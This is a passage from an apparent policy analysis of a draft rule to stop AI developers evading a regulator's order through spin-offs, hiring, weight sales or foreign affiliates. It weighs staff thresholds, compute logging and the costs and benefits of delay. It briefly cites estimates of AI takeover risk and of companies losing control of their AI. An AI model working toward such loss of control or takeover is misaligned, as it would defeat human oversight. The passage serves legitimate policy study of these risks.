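The new company has 13% of the project's team, so it must report to the regulator. Reporting doesn't restrict the company's work. To apply the order, the regulator has to prove that the company is trying to build the same capability and that these 40 people could do it. Useful evidence would include the company's presentation to investors, its plan for the training run and the tests it uses to measure progress.

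Suppose the founders say they are building a model for chemists, but the regulator wrongly disbelieves them and halts a run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten days of idle chips would cost the company about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. A company with $2 billion can absorb that, but one with $50 million might not be able to. The government could cover the cost whenever a company wins its appeal, which would also give officials a reason to be careful.

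If the regulator wrongly believes the founders, it should discover the mistake when they submit the finished model for testing. But a dishonest company wouldn't submit it. Officials might then notice that the company had rented far more chips than a chemistry model needs, or they might not find out until somebody used the model in an attack.

### Case 2: a rival hires the team and licenses the code

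The rival has hired 80% of the project's team, but they make up only 17% of its enlarged research staff, so a 20% rule like FINRA's would not cover the rival. Part 3 avoids this problem by measuring the share of the old team that has moved.

The regulator can prove the transfer from the license and the payroll. To prove that the rival is continuing the project, the regulator would look at what the team does next, as the UK competition authority did with Inflection. The rival's best defense is that it was already building a similar model with its own people. If that is true, an order against the whole company would punish independent work, so the order should cover only work that uses the licensed code or the 240 people. Keeping those people apart from their new colleagues would be difficult, because researchers discuss their work informally.

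If the order were mistaken, the rival would have paid $900 million for code it couldn't use. But it knew about the restriction before it signed and could have made the payment depend on the regulator's approval.

Failure would probably show up as a sudden jump in the rival's score on the hacking test a few months after the deal. That would justify an inspection, although the rival might have improved through a good idea of its own.

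### Case 3: the sale of the weights

The bankruptcy trustee, who sells the company's remaining assets for the creditors, must show that the buyer has accepted the limits. The regulator has to prove only that the files are the restricted weights or a modified copy of them. A buyer could make this harder by training the model further until the files no longer match the restricted weights. Investigators would then need the buyer's training records, or would have to notice that its supposedly new model made the same unusual mistakes as the old one.

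If the original order was a mistake, the creditors lose money. Suppose the limits reduce the best offer from $300 million to $180 million. Lifting the order a year later would give the buyer roughly the $120 million that the creditors lost, unless the sale contract entitled them to a share of the gain.

The seller needs duties too. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a mathematical model of a general-purpose AI developer and a company that adapts its product. When a weak safety rule covers only the adapting company, the developer may cut its own safety work by more than the adapting company adds. A developer that expects a buyer to take on every duty might likewise leave its safety work unfinished. The trustee should therefore have to hand over the test results and a list of known weaknesses.

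Perhaps nobody will want the weights on these terms. The bankrupt company would then own dangerous weights and have no engineers to guard them, so the regulator would need the money and authority to take custody of the weights or delete them.

### Case 4: a foreign affiliate

With 10,000 chips like those in the earlier example, the affiliate needs about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator must prove that the developer controls the affiliate and that the affiliate is continuing the project. The statute would have to expressly cover training abroad by companies under domestic control. Under part 5, an executive who knew of the order and rented the chips to get around it would be personally liable, but a local engineer who thought the work was legal would not.

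If the regulator is wrong and the affiliate is building a translation system, the order interrupts lawful work in another country. That country's government may object and might tell the affiliate to continue.

Records of computing use could expose the run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the computing time for every task and details such as the user, the model and the data. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a developer with 50,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000, and the run would take more than two and a half years. A developer with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000 and finish in a little over three months.

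### Case 6: safety staff who leave

The 30 people who leave are 10% of the project's team, so their company has to file a report. The regulator can apply the order only if it proves that they are trying to build the same capability. They aren't doing that if they study how to make existing models safer, but if they decide they need their own leading model for that research, they may have to meet the same conditions as their old employer.

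The 30 people's old employer could complain to the regulator to delay a new competitor. Officials should not issue an order based on such a complaint alone. Even if the regulator later applied the order to their new company, none of the 30 would be personally liable, because they did not set up the company to evade anything. If the rule failed here, fewer safety staff would resign or report dangers because they would fear an investigation, and this effect might be hard to notice.

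The opposite failure is that a careful company becomes another competitor in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic's founders thought a new company could reduce risk across the industry because other developers could copy its safety methods and would have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. But Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

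*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the second effect with a mathematical model of competing developers. Going from two developers to three raises the share of computing that each uses to make models more capable from 11% to 50%, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The inputs are illustrative, and the model gives every developer the same safety effort, so it leaves out the advantage that the founders in case 6 hope to have. It still shows how much safer they would have to be to offset the extra competition.

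### Setting the staff threshold

Part 3 could use a number other than 5%. To see what would change, suppose 20 teams leave restricted projects of 300 people each over several years. Five teams, with 12, 25, 40, 70 and 150 members, intend to continue the forbidden work. The other 15 have harmless plans and 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 30, 35 and 50 members. The team of 40 is case 1, and the harmless team of 30 is case 6.

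| Threshold | Members needed | Does case 1 report? | Does case 6 report? | Evading teams missed (of 5) | Harmless teams that must report (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 12 |
| 5% | 15 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 30 | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 36 | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 60 | No | No | 3 | 0 |

A threshold of 12% separates the two cases only because of the team sizes in the example, since a team's size doesn't show what it plans to do. The founders in case 1 could stay under the threshold by hiring 35 people and bringing in the other five a year later. If 50 safety staff had left in case 6, any threshold that caught case 1 would have caught them too.

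Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% catches one more evading team and makes four more harmless teams report. This is worthwhile if missing an evading team is more than four times as bad as an unnecessary report, which it surely is if a report costs a company $50,000 in legal fees. The seven harmless teams would then spend $350,000 in total. The threshold can be low only because crossing it triggers just a report. If it automatically stopped a company's training, and each of the seven had already rented chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, they would lose almost $300 million a month.

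Even at 5%, the evading team of 12 doesn't have to report. Part 2 still applies to the team, but the regulator would have to find it without a report.

### Case 5: the independent rival

The rival in case 5 finishes its model nine months after the order. It has hired nobody from the project and has none of the code. It set out to build the same capability, but that alone does not make its work a continuation of the project. Otherwise an order against one developer would stop every competitor trying to build the same capability.

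If the rival trains or sells its model in the regulator's country, part 1 requires it to submit the model for testing. To issue a second order, the regulator then has to prove only that the model is dangerous. If the test is wrong, both companies lose time and customers until a judge or a better test corrects the mistake.

The rival might also claim falsely that it developed the capability independently. Dated records of its experiments would help to check this, since a developer that did the work itself should have months of failed attempts to show. A finished model without such records would suggest copying.

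But if the rival is abroad and uses the model only there, no part of the rule applies, and the order delays the capability by nine months at most.

### The argument that the order is futile

Fried and Reiter object that rivals will take whatever work a cautious company gives up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a stronger version of this objection, warning that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also argued in June 2026 that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic thought necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a similar view among other American AI leaders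 that July. These companies have a financial interest in the argument because they would lose money by stopping alone, but it could still be right.

An order could do harm, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone uses the first developer's model for a devastating attack if that developer finishes it in March. The rival is less careful, so the chance is 14% if the rival finishes first. If nobody does anything useful during the nine months, the order postpones the danger but raises it from 10% to 14%.

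The results of Gan's model are less gloomy. Three equally advanced developers start with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that slowed all three equally would reduce it to 6%, so restraint by one developer achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

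Most of that gain doesn't depend on the rivals' reaction. Each developer contributes a third of the total hazard at the start, so removing nearly all of one developer's share would lower the chance to about 61% even if the rivals changed nothing. Their slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points. Adding up the developers' hazards makes sense if each company might lose control of its own AI. It makes less sense for a hacking tool, because an attacker needs only one company's model, and the futility argument is much stronger for that kind of danger.

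Rivals might also stop voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that both lose everything in a disaster. The firms keep racing when the risk is low, but once it is high enough, mutual restraint is stable and racing no longer is. Under restraint, the leader can pause while the follower races until it draws level, and both then hold back until safety research catches up. Applied to case 5, this means that the order wouldn't slow the rival before December. Whether the rival stops once it has drawn level depends on how dangerous it thinks the model is.

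The same paper finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. This is a good reason for part 1 to cover models that a company uses only internally.

### When delay is worth having

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Amodei believes an extra year or two would be far more useful now, because current models show both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

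In Gan's model, slowing down is harmful if safety research adds no knowledge, because the world spends longer with dangerous systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a 12-month pause in which a developer moves all the computing power it uses for capability research to safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 15% if everything the developer learns still applies to later models, and to about 30% if only half does.

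Those results are for a single developer, but in case 5 the rival also has to learn from the work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models competition between countries, assumes that a follower builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. The regulator could help by making the restrained developer publish its safety methods, but not the methods that made its model so capable.

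For a hacking capability, the most useful work may be repairing software. Suppose the restricted model has found 2,000 serious flaws, and software companies can fix 200 a month. If the regulator gives them the list, they can fix 1,800 in the nine months before the rival's model arrives. In the invented example, the order is worthwhile if the repairs reduce the rival's 14% risk to less than 10%, a cut of about 29%. If the risk falls in proportion to the number of flaws left, that takes about three months, so the order clearly helps when there are nine. If there were only three weeks, the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the companies would fix about 140 flaws, and the order would do more harm than good.

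The result also depends on how careful the rival is. If it is as careful as the first developer, even a short delay reduces the risk, provided someone uses the time. If it is much more reckless, nine months of repairs may not be enough. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which could be a lot if the model is also good at medical research.

The regulator could also use the time to persuade the rival. Under the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, other developers learn of a dangerous capability as soon as someone discovers it, and also pause related work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith explains why they might agree. In one example, a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. It has a reason to rush if it expects the competitor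 to rush. But if it expects the competitor to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so it may well prefer to wait too.

Visible restraint by one side might change what the other expects. A contributor to *How to think about slowing AI* calls such restraint a costly signal, meaning that others believe it because it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview did not have this effect on OpenAI, but Anthropic was restricting its own product, and no regulator was asking others to follow.

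Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", in which a developer slows down only as far as it can without falling behind, and "dropping out of the race". The order in case 5 begins as the first and becomes the second in December. In its policy, Anthropic commits only to the first. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

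The draft rule should therefore require a hearing when an independent rival catches up, rather than end the order automatically. Two dangerous models can be worse than one, and a restrained developer would have a reason to exaggerate its rival's progress. At the hearing, the regulator would have to show what the order could still achieve, such as allowing time to finish the repairs. A regulator can also use a developer's nine-month lead only once, so if it uses the lead on a mildly dangerous model, it may have no time left when a much worse one appears.

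Nine months may be far too short for harder problems. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate to develop AI slowly over ten years, and 75% if almost nobody tries to prevent one. If making AI controllable takes ten years, delaying one company will not provide enough time, but it could still let hospitals and power companies fix their software.

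The regulator should say at the start what the delay is for and publish its progress each month. If software companies have fixed only 50 of the 2,000 flaws by June, officials still have six months to find out why.
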